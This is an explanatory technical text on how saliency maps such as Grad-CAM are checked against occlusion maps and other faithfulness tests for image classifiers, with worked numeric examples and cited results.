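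A small step takes a lot of computation, because halving the step roughly quadruples the number of runs. Centring the square on every pixel of a 224 by 224 image takes 50,176 runs, plus one for the original image. A step of 16 pixels reduces the 50,176 runs to 196 and gives a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as Grad-CAM's for VGG-16. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and one partial backward pass, from the score to the last convolutional layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes the choice of square and step as a trade-off between the amount of computation and the quality of the results.

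In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) timed the methods on a prostate cancer classifier based on VGG-16. Occlusion took 1.06 seconds for each tile of a microscope slide, and GradCAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, took 0.08 seconds. For a slide with 1,499 tiles, occlusion took about 27 minutes and GradCAM++ took just over two. Occlusion also used 36 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 1.6 for GradCAM++, possibly because the software processed many covered copies at once.

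At a second per tile, occlusion is fast enough to explain a single image. But Krebs and colleagues wanted maps of 87 slides each time they revised their model, and switching from occlusion to HiResCAM cut the wait from 3.3 days to two hours. Occlusion's slowness also helps explain why researchers tend to use it to check faster methods on a sample of images, and rely on the faster methods for everyday work.

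### Before or after the softmax?

Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, as did Bansal and colleagues. Grad-CAM instead uses the raw score before softmax. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes the choice as still debated, and either option can hide something important.

Probabilities barely change when the network is very confident. Suppose only two classes matter, with raw scores of 20 for "tiger cat" and 5 for "boxer". The probability of "tiger cat" is about 0.9999997. If hiding the ears lowers the cat's raw score to 15, the network has lost a good deal of evidence, yet the probability falls by less than 0.00005. Cai gives a real example in which ResNet-18, a mid-2010s classifier, assigned "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. A Grad-CAM map based on that probability failed to highlight the animal. An occlusion map doesn't use gradients, but it would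 also be nearly blank if hiding each square on its own barely changed the probability.

A class's raw score doesn't show how it compares with the scores of other classes. If hiding the dog lowers only the "boxer" score, a map of the raw "tiger cat" score shows no effect, even though the network now assigns "tiger cat" a higher probability.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a more basic problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores $z_k$, so adding the same amount $t$ to all of them leaves every probability unchanged:

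$$\frac{e^{z_c + t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + t}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

In the paper's demonstration, $t$ depends on activity in one corner of the network's last pooling layer. The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as before, but Grad-CAM maps based on its raw scores become strongly distorted, while maps based on the probabilities stay the same. Occlusion would have the same weakness, because hiding the part of the image that feeds that corner would change $t$ and therefore every raw score. Such an extreme case has to be built deliberately, but ordinary networks may contain milder versions, because training normally rewards the right probabilities and doesn't penalize shifts that all the raw scores share.

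*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities because training compares them with the correct answers, while the raw scores are only an intermediate step. Cai combines the two by adding the raw score to the logarithm of the probability, which preserves a signal when the network is almost certain. In an occlusion test, probabilities are better for learning why the network preferred one label to the others, and raw scores are better for learning what it counts as evidence for a single class. An occlusion map that serves as a reference for Grad-CAM should use raw scores, or the two maps will describe different quantities.

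### When hiding a patch raises the score

Hiding the dog's face in the six-patch example raised the score by half a point. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret such rises as a possible sign of another class that the network confuses with the one being tested. Their occlusion maps show rises in red and falls in blue, which is easy to misread because red in their Grad-CAM maps marks evidence for the class.

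Negative evidence of this kind is real. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, starting with those that counted most strongly against the class, the score went up. Researchers differ on how to treat it. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) counts only falls in the score, so the dog's face and the wall would both get zero. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), on detecting depression from brain recordings, uses the size of the change regardless of sign. The dog's face would then get the same value as the cat's paws, although the face counts against "tiger cat" and the paws count for it.

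Ignoring the sign of the score change makes sense if the aim is to find every region that affects the score, but a map can also serve this aim while keeping the sign. For example, *Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?* (2026) describes a similar test on eye scans, which removes a patch's features inside the network instead of its pixels. A positive value means that the removal lowered the glaucoma score, and a negative value means that it raised the score. Both indicate that the prediction is sensitive to the patch. A map of evidence for one class needs the sign so that readers can tell evidence for the class from evidence against it.

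### Is an occlusion map local?

Occlusion is appealing as a locally accurate reference because it measures the model directly. When the cat's face was hidden, the network's score dropped by 6. Grad-CAM and LIME only approximate the network, so both can misdescribe it in ways that a direct measurement can't.

However, a covered photograph may not be close to the original. A 35-pixel square covers 2.4% of a 224 by 224 image, but it can completely change every pixel beneath it, and the size of that change depends on the fill. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list occlusion alongside LIME as a method that depends on which neighbourhood counts as local. For an occlusion map, the neighbourhood is the set of copies of the photograph with one square covered. The map is exact for those copies, but it includes no measurements for a photograph that is slightly darker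 or has two squares covered.

Ancona and colleagues use the word more strictly. They call a method local if it describes vanishingly small changes, as a plain gradient map does. They class occlusion as global, because it compares a feature's presence with its absence, although it still explains only one photograph. For a single pixel $x_i$ and a fill of zero, they show how the drop relates to the gradient:

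$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial S_c(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\right|_{\tilde{x} = x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]}} d\alpha$$

$S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $x_{[x_i = 0]}$ is the photograph with pixel $i$ set to zero. The integral is the average gradient as the pixel goes from zero to its real value. The drop in score is therefore this average gradient multiplied by the pixel's real value, whereas a gradient map shows only the gradient at that value.

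The slope at the original photograph can be misleading. Suppose the score depends on how visible the cat's ears are, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). The score rises steadily from 0 to 4 as visibility goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. In the original photograph, visibility is 1 and the slope is zero, so a gradient gives the ears no importance, even though hiding them lowers the score by 4. Both results are correct, but the gradient only measures the effect of making the ears slightly less visible, and someone looking at a heatmap probably wants to know what would happen without them.

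Gradients and occlusion can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts a person's capital as $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. Judged by the gradient, the second investment is almost ten times as important as the first. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, removing the first lowers the prediction by $105,000, while removing the second lowers it by $10,000.

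The link to gradients also suggests a way to save time. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis* treats the change caused by covering a small region as small, and estimates the covered score from the gradient at the original input:

$$f(\bar{x}) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot (\bar{x} - x)$$

A single backward pass then gives the gradient for every position of the square. This works well if the score changes at a nearly constant rate as the region disappears. In the ears example, it would predict a drop of 0, but the real drop is 4. Because the shortcut is another approximation rather than a direct measurement, it is a doubtful reference for checking gradient-based methods.

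## How closely do saliency maps agree with occlusion maps?

An occlusion map records drops in a score, while a saliency map's scale depends on the method used, so subtracting one map from the other is meaningless. Researchers usually compare only how the two maps rank the regions. They use a rank correlation, normally Spearman's, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated.

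### Spearman's rank correlation

The calculation starts by ranking the regions in each map from most to least important. If no regions tie, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of regions and $d_i$ is the difference between region $i$'s two ranks. Suppose a saliency method gives these values to the six patches of the boxer and tiger cat photograph:

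| Patch | Drop when hidden | Rank | Saliency | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat's face) | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| B (striped flank) | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| C (cat's tail) | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| D (cat's paws) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| E (wall) | 0 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| F (dog's face) | −0.5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.771$. The two maps rank 12 of the 15 pairs of patches in the same order. With only six patches, this could still be chance, since 37 of the 720 possible orders (about 5%) would give a $\rho$ at least this high.

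The result also depends on how the tester treats the dog's face, because hiding it raised the score. If the tester sets negative drops to zero, the wall and the dog's face tie for last place. Tied regions share the average of their ranks, here 5.5, and the calculation then needs the general formula

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

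where $r_i$ and $s_i$ are region $i$'s ranks in the two maps and the bars mean averages. The correlation falls to 0.725. If the tester ignores the sign instead, the dog's face ties with the cat's paws, although the saliency map puts it last, and the correlation falls to 0.580. The photograph, the network and the saliency map are the same in all three calculations, so a published correlation is hard to interpret without its sign rule.

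Grad-CAM adds ties of its own by setting every negative cell to zero. If a share $t$ of the cells in a large grid are zero, the map's correlation with a map that has no ties can't exceed $\sqrt{1-t^3}$. This limit is 0.94 when half the cells are zero and 0.70 when four fifths are.

Rank correlation also weights the order of unimportant regions as heavily as the order of important ones. Swapping the ranks of the wall and the dog's face lowers the correlation exactly as much as swapping those of the cat's face and its flank. In most photographs, much of the picture is background, where the drops are close to zero and their order may mean very little. If two maps agreed perfectly about the most important tenth of the regions and ordered the rest at random, their correlation would be about $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$. This is low, even though a reader would probably find the two maps interchangeable.

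### The experiment in the Grad-CAM paper

Selvaraju and colleagues used the 2,510 validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection that labels 20 kinds of everyday object. For each photograph, they calculated the rank correlation between the occlusion map and the map from each explanation method, then averaged the correlations for each method.

| Method | Average rank correlation with occlusion |
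|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful "compared to all existing methods". The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad because it left out LIME and plain gradients.

The full paper describes the experiment in a few sentences. In a shorter version, Selvaraju and colleagues report only the figures for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and describe the correlation as one between "patch intensities". Neither version includes the network behind the figures, the size of the squares in this experiment, the resolution of the comparison, the sign rule, the spread of the correlations across photographs, or which object's score they used when a photograph contained several.

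The network was probably VGG-16 or AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier, since Selvaraju and colleagues used PASCAL versions of both in their accompanying human studies. CAM doesn't work on either network without a rebuild. On a network where CAM does work, Grad-CAM's map differs from CAM's only by a constant factor, which can't affect ranks, and by the final ReLU. The gap between 0.254 and 0.208 therefore probably comes from a difference between networks or from the ReLU, not from a better way of weighting the feature maps.

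It is also unclear whether the drops were in raw scores or probabilities. The paper refers only to "CNN scores", but *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) describes them as drops in probability.

The unreported spread matters most for the smallest gap, the 0.007 between Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM. With 2,510 photographs, the standard error of an average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by about 50. If the differences between these two methods had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.004, and the gap would be less than two standard errors. Grad-CAM's lead of 0.086 over Guided Backpropagation would exceed two standard errors with almost any plausible spread.

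### What the five numbers show

Grad-CAM's maps agree with occlusion maps better than Guided Backpropagation's do. Multiplying Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's raised its correlation with the occlusion maps from 0.168 to 0.261, so Grad-CAM added information that Guided Backpropagation lacked. Some of this advantage was predictable, because the occlusion maps for "dog" and "cat" differ, and Guided Backpropagation can't match both when it produces nearly the same map for each.

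Grad-CAM may also have had an easier task. It explains only the layers after the last convolutional layer, whereas Guided Backpropagation goes back to the pixels. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* compares methods at the same layer, using a grid of four photographs, and measures how much of each map falls on the right one. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients as an image changes gradually from a blank fill into the photograph, did poorly at the pixels but about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. On VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, blurring its pixel-level maps was enough to beat Grad-CAM. This suggests that the choice of layer and the smoothness of the maps could account for part of Grad-CAM's lead, although locating a photograph in a grid isn't the same as matching an occlusion map.

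All five correlations are low. If the values in the two maps follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.254 means that the maps agree roughly 59% of the time about which of two random regions matters more. Guided Backpropagation's 0.168 corresponds to 56%, and chance would give 50%. But maps that match perfectly on the top tenth of regions and nowhere else would have a similar correlation, 0.27. The average correlation therefore doesn't show whether the maps agree weakly across the whole picture or very closely on a small object, a difference that would matter a lot to someone reading the heatmap.

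A significance test wouldn't settle how closely the maps agree. The standard test assumes that every region is an independent observation, but neighbouring patches tend to show the same object, and overlapping squares hide some of the same pixels. The p-value also depends on the number of regions, which is arbitrary. For one photograph, a correlation of 0.254 has a p-value of about 0.08 on a 7 by 7 grid and about 0.0003 on a 14 by 14 grid. Stretching the same two maps to 50,176 pixels would bring the p-value close to zero without adding any information.

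Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brain maps. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* treats the correlation itself as meaningful but rejects ordinary p-values for this reason. According to *The cellular correlates and adolescent reorganisation of cortical myelination networks*, similarity between neighbouring areas can produce too many false positives. Both papers generate random maps that are as smooth as one of the two brain maps. The p-value is the share of random maps that correlate with the other brain map at least as strongly as the real one does. Testers could use the same method on heatmaps.

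Averaging over thousands of photographs removes much of this luck, but not a bias they all share. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so a fixed blob, bright in the centre and dark at the edges, might correlate with many occlusion maps without using the network at all. The blob's average correlation would be a sensible baseline. Grad-CAM's 0.254 would look unimpressive if the blob scored 0.2, but much better if it scored 0.02.

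Selvaraju and colleagues did use a baseline in another experiment, where they compared Grad-CAM with maps of where people looked when answering questions about pictures. Grad-CAM's correlation with the human maps was 0.136 over 1,374 question-image pairs, while random maps scored zero. Random maps are an easy baseline to beat, though, because they aren't concentrated at the centre of the image.

The colonoscopy study *endoExplain* (2026) shows why heatmaps should be compared with a baseline. It notes that lesions near the middle of the image can inflate a heatmap's apparent accuracy. It also reports that deleting random pixels lowered the classifier's score and, in one of its two groups of images, lowered it more than deleting the pixels ranked highest in any of the CAM heatmaps.

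The comparison also needs an estimate of the highest correlation a heatmap could be expected to reach. A second occlusion map of the same photograph, made with a different size of square, would help to provide one. Suppose maps made with 35-pixel and 45-pixel squares correlated at only 0.5, because each combined a shared pattern with equally large, unrelated details of its own. A heatmap that reproduced the shared pattern perfectly would correlate with each map at about $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, and to score higher against one of them it would also have to match that map's own details. It would then be fairer to compare 0.254 with 0.71 than with 1. Selvaraju and colleagues had occlusion maps at several sizes but don't report how well the maps agreed with each other.

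### Other tasks, grids and networks

Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, made a similar comparison with a different reference, LIME scores. They divided each 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid, calculated a LIME score for each patch from 1,000 random combinations of hidden patches, and compared the scores with the heatmap using Spearman's correlation. LIME scores differ slightly from an occlusion map because they measure a patch's effect while other patches are also hidden.

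The three tested classifiers use the same fixed convolutional layers from the EfficientNet-B0 network. CAM and Grad-CAM give essentially the same map on these classifiers. The other method, bounded logit attention, adds a small module that learns which cells of the last feature maps the classifier should use.

| Task | CAM | Bounded logit attention |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 120 breeds of dog | 0.33 | 0.47 |
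| 200 species of bird | 0.08 | 0.37 |

CAM's correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.08 although the convolutional layers did not change, so a single number probably can't describe how faithful CAM or Grad-CAM is. The coarseness of the 7 by 7 map can't fully explain the drop, because the new module reached 0.37 with a grid of the same size. It may explain part of the drop, since bird species may differ in markings too small for the map to show.

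Baumhauer and colleagues call correlations of this size moderate and conclude that their method is about as faithful as CAM on the first two tasks and considerably more faithful on the third. Their comparison also lacks a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling would be easy to estimate here by drawing another 1,000 random combinations and taking the square root of the correlation between the two sets of LIME scores.

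Hesse and colleagues ran the largest version of the test, on the whole ImageNet validation set. They split each image into 16 patches, hid one patch at a time, and recorded the drop in the raw score of the correct class. They then added up the saliency in each patch and calculated Spearman's correlation between these sums and the drops. On ResNet-50, a standard network from the mid-2010s, the correlation was 0.342 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for the best version of Integrated Gradients.

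The order reversed when Hesse and colleagues trained the network further on images with a patch missing, so that its training data included such images. Grad-CAM then scored 0.236 and Integrated Gradients 0.255. Selvaraju and colleagues describe no such training, so Grad-CAM's lead in the original experiment might have disappeared with it.

The number of patches affected the scores even more. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. The methods' rankings with 16 and 64 patches were similar, with a correlation of 0.90. This kind of test can therefore show which of two methods agrees better with occlusion on one grid, but comparing 0.254 from one paper with 0.342 from another is pointless.

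The signs of saliency values mattered on real photographs too. Replacing the values from the best version of Integrated Gradients with their absolute values cut its score from 0.255 to 0.125. Scores also depended on the network. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer and deeper versions of ResNet than on ResNet-50.

BagNet-33 provides the closest thing to an upper limit on agreement. This network scores small windows of the image separately and averages the results, so a map of the window scores shows nearly its whole calculation. That map's correlation with occlusion was 0.797, so hiding patches or using ranks does not by itself make low scores unavoidable for other methods. Their scores could still be low because the networks combine evidence from distant parts of an image, which no map with one number per patch can describe fully.

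Krebs and colleagues, who were looking for a faster method than occlusion, measured the share of each heatmap's total brightness that fell where the occlusion map was bright. This measure avoids the problem of ranking the background. HiResCAM agreed well throughout, and GradCAM++ agreed much better than CAM. However, all three methods beat occlusion in a separate faithfulness test that removed the highlighted pixels. If that test is right, some of the disagreement between heatmaps and occlusion maps comes from errors in the occlusion maps.

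### Regions that cannot affect the score

Occlusion is a safer reference when the tester knows part of the answer in advance. The tester can arrange this by cutting the connections between part of an image and the score. Any importance a method then assigns to that part is wrong, regardless of any disagreement about fills, square sizes or ranks.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* calls its version DiFull, for "fully disconnected". DiFull arranges four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and passes each through the convolutional layers separately. Each photograph has its own final classification step, so only the top left photograph can influence the top left score. The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left, which tests whether a method marks anything that looks like that class or only the object that the score depends on.

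An ordinary grid can't test this, because when a network processes the whole grid at once, a second dog may raise the "dog" score, and a map that marks both dogs may be correct. The paper shows an example with two breeds in which the occlusion map itself marks both animals. After the disconnection, covering the second dog can't change the score, so occlusion gives it exactly zero, except where the covering square overlaps the border between photographs and also hides part of the first dog.

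Suppose a feature map has a value of 4 on each of two identical dogs, and the score is the value on the left dog. Grad-CAM marks both dogs because it averages the gradients over all positions.

| | Left dog (used) | Right dog (disconnected) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map value | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient of the score | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (value × average gradient of 0.5) | 2 | 2 |
| HiResCAM (value × its own gradient) | 4 | 0 |
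| Drop when hidden | 4 | 0 |

The gradients indicate the correct photograph, but averaging them removes that information. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation skip this step and do much better. They placed almost all of their saliency on the correct photograph, because no gradient can flow through a missing connection.

This nearly reverses the result of the correlation experiment, where Guided Backpropagation came last. It doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation is a good method, because DiFull doesn't measure how a map ranks the regions inside the correct photograph. A method could also get a perfect result on DiFull and still have all of Guided Backpropagation's known faults, such as producing maps that hardly change when the network's weights are random. The paper therefore treats DiFull as a minimum requirement.

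Methods that hide parts of the image can also fail the test. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and credits the pixels that remain visible when the score is high, did poorly with 1,000 random masks. A pixel in a disconnected photograph can receive credit because it was often visible at the same time as the dog that affected the score.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) took a network similar to VGG-16 and, before training it, permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of its 14 by 14 feature maps to the next layer. As a result, nothing in the bottom 54 rows of pixels, about 24% of the image, could affect any score. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs reasonably well. Its top answer was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network with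 those weights intact.

They then made test images with two objects of the same class, one above the wall and one in the unseen strip. One set combined real ImageNet photographs, and the other came from an image generator. For each heatmap $\Lambda$ they calculated

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{unseen}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The correct result is 0, and a map with the same brightness everywhere would score about 0.49. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the combined photographs and 0.216 on the generated ones. EigenCAM, which ignores the class, scored 0.517 and 0.558, worse than the uniform map. HiResCAM scored 0.000 on both. An occlusion square that lay entirely within the strip would also give exactly zero, since it would change only numbers that the network later multiplies by zero.

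A map with a score of 0.227 has only about 5% of its squared brightness in the strip, so the error is smaller than the score may suggest. It is still serious in principle, because a reader of the heatmap would conclude that the lower object helped the classification, when the network could not have used it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the fault doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of photographs. Their theorem covers a small network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random starting weights, in which the lower half of the image is disconnected. If the network has $V$ feature maps and $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at a position is at least

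$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image under that position, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random weights, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after the network shrinks them. The bound depends on what is in the patch but not on whether the patch is connected to the score. Grad-CAM should therefore highlight any part of the image with some content, whether or not the network uses it. The theorem applies only before training, so the experiment with the trained network was necessary.

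HiResCAM's map can differ from the occlusion map despite its perfect score. Each cell of the last feature maps responds to a much larger area of the photograph than the 16-pixel square it occupies on the heatmap. With only the top five rows of cells connected, HiResCAM's map is essentially blank below about pixel row 80, but pixels as far down as row 170 can still affect the score through the cells above them. Covering those pixels might change the score, and an occlusion map would show the change.

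The effect of Grad-CAM's fault depends on the network. In VGG-16, the layers after the last feature maps treat each position differently, so the gradients vary from cell to cell and their average can mislead. ResNet-50 averages each feature map before its final layer, which makes the gradient the same at every position in the map. Averaging these gradients doesn't change them, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM rank the cells of the last feature maps identically on an unmodified ResNet-50.

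## What happens when highlighted regions are removed in order?

An occlusion map shows how the model's score changes when each region is hidden on its own. Other tests, which don't need an occlusion map, hide regions in the order the saliency map ranks them and measure how quickly the score falls. If a saliency map ranks the cat's face first and the wall last, hiding the face should cause most of the drop.

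### Deletion and insertion curves

The 2018 paper on RISE introduced two widely used tests of this kind, deletion and insertion. To make a deletion curve, the tester follows these steps:

1. Rank the regions of the image, which may be single pixels, from most to least important according to the saliency map.
2. Replace the top region with a fill, run the network, and record the probability of the class.
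3. Replace the next region as well, leaving the first one hidden, and record the new probability.
4. Continue until nothing of the photograph is left.
5. Plot the probabilities against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

An insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of the fill and adds the photograph's regions back in the same order. A good map should give a small deletion area, because the probability collapses early, and a large insertion area, because it recovers early. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the areas as

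$$\text{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot (1-m_k) + z \odot m_k\big), \qquad \text{ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot m_k + z \odot (1-m_k)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is the fill, $f$ gives the probability of the class, and the mask $m_k$ is 1 on the $k$ highest-ranked of the $N$ regions and 0 elsewhere.

The six-patch photograph can serve as an example again. The saliency map ranked the patches flank, face, paws, wall, tail, dog, while the occlusion map ranked them face, flank, tail, paws, wall, dog. Suppose the untouched photograph has a "tiger cat" probability of 0.90 and the network responds as follows:

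| Patches removed or added | Deletion, saliency order | Deletion, occlusion order | Insertion, saliency order | Insertion, occlusion order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area | 0.258 | 0.175 | 0.658 | 0.767 |

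The occlusion order does better on both curves. Most of the saliency map's disadvantage on deletion comes from the first row, where its order removes the flank and leaves the face in view. The second row is the same for both orders because both have removed the face and the flank by then.

Swapping two regions that are adjacent in a ranking changes only one point on each curve, and that point barely moves if both regions are background. The curves, unlike the rank correlation, are therefore barely affected by the order of regions that hardly matter.

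Deletion shows whether the network can still make its prediction without the highlighted regions, and insertion shows whether those regions alone are enough. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) formally defines deletion as removing the least important features first. With the same fill, the deletion area under this definition is one minus the insertion area, so it adds no information. The usual deletion curve, which removes the most important regions first, does add some because it tests the network on a different set of images from insertion.

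### Average drop and Fake-CAM

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced a quicker test called average drop, which needs only one altered image per photograph. The tester multiplies the photograph by its saliency map, so that bright regions of the map stay visible and dark ones fade to black, and runs the network on the result. If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. Over $n$ photographs, the average is

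$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\max(0,\; Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is the confidence on the full photograph and $O_i$ the confidence on the masked one. Like insertion, the test checks whether the highlighted regions are enough on their own. But it uses the map's values as well as their order, so it can distinguish between two maps with identical rankings. A companion measure counts how often confidence rises.

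On ImageNet, with VGG-16, the average drop in confidence was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM. Confidence rose on 17.05% of photographs with Grad-CAM++ and 13.42% with Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ again had the smaller drop (19.53% against 28.54%), but Grad-CAM raised confidence more often. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take the results as evidence that Grad-CAM++ is more faithful. They also observe that Grad-CAM's maps generally have lower values on the object. Multiplying the photograph by lower values darkens the object, so brightness may explain part of the difference.

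To expose this weakness, researchers built Fake-CAM, a map that is 0 at one corner pixel and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying a 224 by 224 photograph by this map leaves 50,175 of its 50,176 pixels unchanged, so the average drop is close to zero, an almost perfect result. The tiny change in confidence could be a rise or a fall, so the companion measure might count a rise in about half the photographs, far more than for Grad-CAM++. But the map is the same for every photograph, class and network, so it contains no information about what influenced a prediction.

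A map can score well on average drop by keeping the evidence, even if it also keeps everything else. This is harder with deletion and insertion, which remove or add the same number of pixels at each step for every map. Fake-CAM gives all the pixels but one the same value, so its curves would depend on how the software breaks ties.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) kept deletion and insertion but left out average drop and its companion measure in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, a paper on a new variant of Grad-CAM. They cite the 2024 paper on Opti-CAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, which found a flaw in both omitted measures and proposed a corrected alternative. Leaving out average drop seems right when the maps cover different amounts of the image, but average drop could still be informative if every map had to keep the same share of the pixels.

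### Faithfulness correlation

Deletion and insertion only try sets of regions that the map puts at the top or the bottom of its ranking. Faithfulness correlation uses random sets instead. The tester hides a random subset $S$ of the regions, adds up the saliency values $a_i$ inside it, and records the fall in the score. After many subsets, the result is the correlation

$$\text{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

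where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the photograph with the subset hidden.

In the six-patch example, the face and the wall have a total saliency of 0.8, the flank and the paws 1.2, and the tail and the dog's face 0.1. If the drops in the raw score add up, hiding these pairs lowers it by 6, 3.5 and 0.5 points. The correlation between total saliency and the drop in score is 0.67 for these three subsets, though a real test would use many more.

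This test shows whether saliency values can be treated as amounts, so that removing a region with twice the saliency has about twice the effect. A rank correlation with an occlusion map can't show that, because it uses only the order of the values, and the map is made by hiding one region at a time. Fake-CAM would have no advantage on this test, because nearly all subsets of equal size would have the same total saliency.

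### Remove-and-retrain

Hiding parts of a photograph creates an out-of-distribution input, an image unlike those the network was trained on. The score might then fall because the picture looks strange, not because the evidence is gone. To address this, testers using remove-and-retrain (ROAR) make a saliency map for every training image, hide the highest-ranked pixels, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the hidden pixels held information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere.

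ROAR measures how much accuracy a new network loses when it is trained on images without the highlighted pixels, which doesn't show whether the original network used those pixels. For example, the original might recognise tiger cats by their ears, even though the stripes would work just as well. A perfect map would mark the ears and ROAR would remove them, but the new network would learn the stripes and stay accurate. ROAR would then score the faithful map poorly. It is better suited to finding where the useful information lies in a dataset's images than to explaining one trained network.

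*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes two other problems. The shape of the hidden area can reveal the class. For example, a cat-shaped hole strongly suggests that the image showed a cat. ROAR also requires training a separate network for each explanation method, which takes a lot of computation.

### Do the tests agree?

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, scored eight methods on ImageNet photographs with several tests. The methods new to this comparison are AdaSISE, a variant of RISE that uses the network's own feature maps as masks; TAME, which trains an attention module to produce the map; LRP, which passes the score back through the network by fixed rules; and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the photograph. The results for ResNet-50 were:

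| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 14.0% |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 47.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 15.0% |
| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 27.5% |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 66.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 94.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 96.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 97.0% |

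When the methods are ranked from best to worst in each column, the rank correlation between insertion and deletion is −0.62. Integrated Gradients comes first on deletion and seventh on insertion. Insertion and average drop, which both test whether the highlighted regions are enough for the model's prediction, have a rank correlation of 0.93. The table covers only eight methods, but the reversal is large enough that the choice of method would depend on which column is used.

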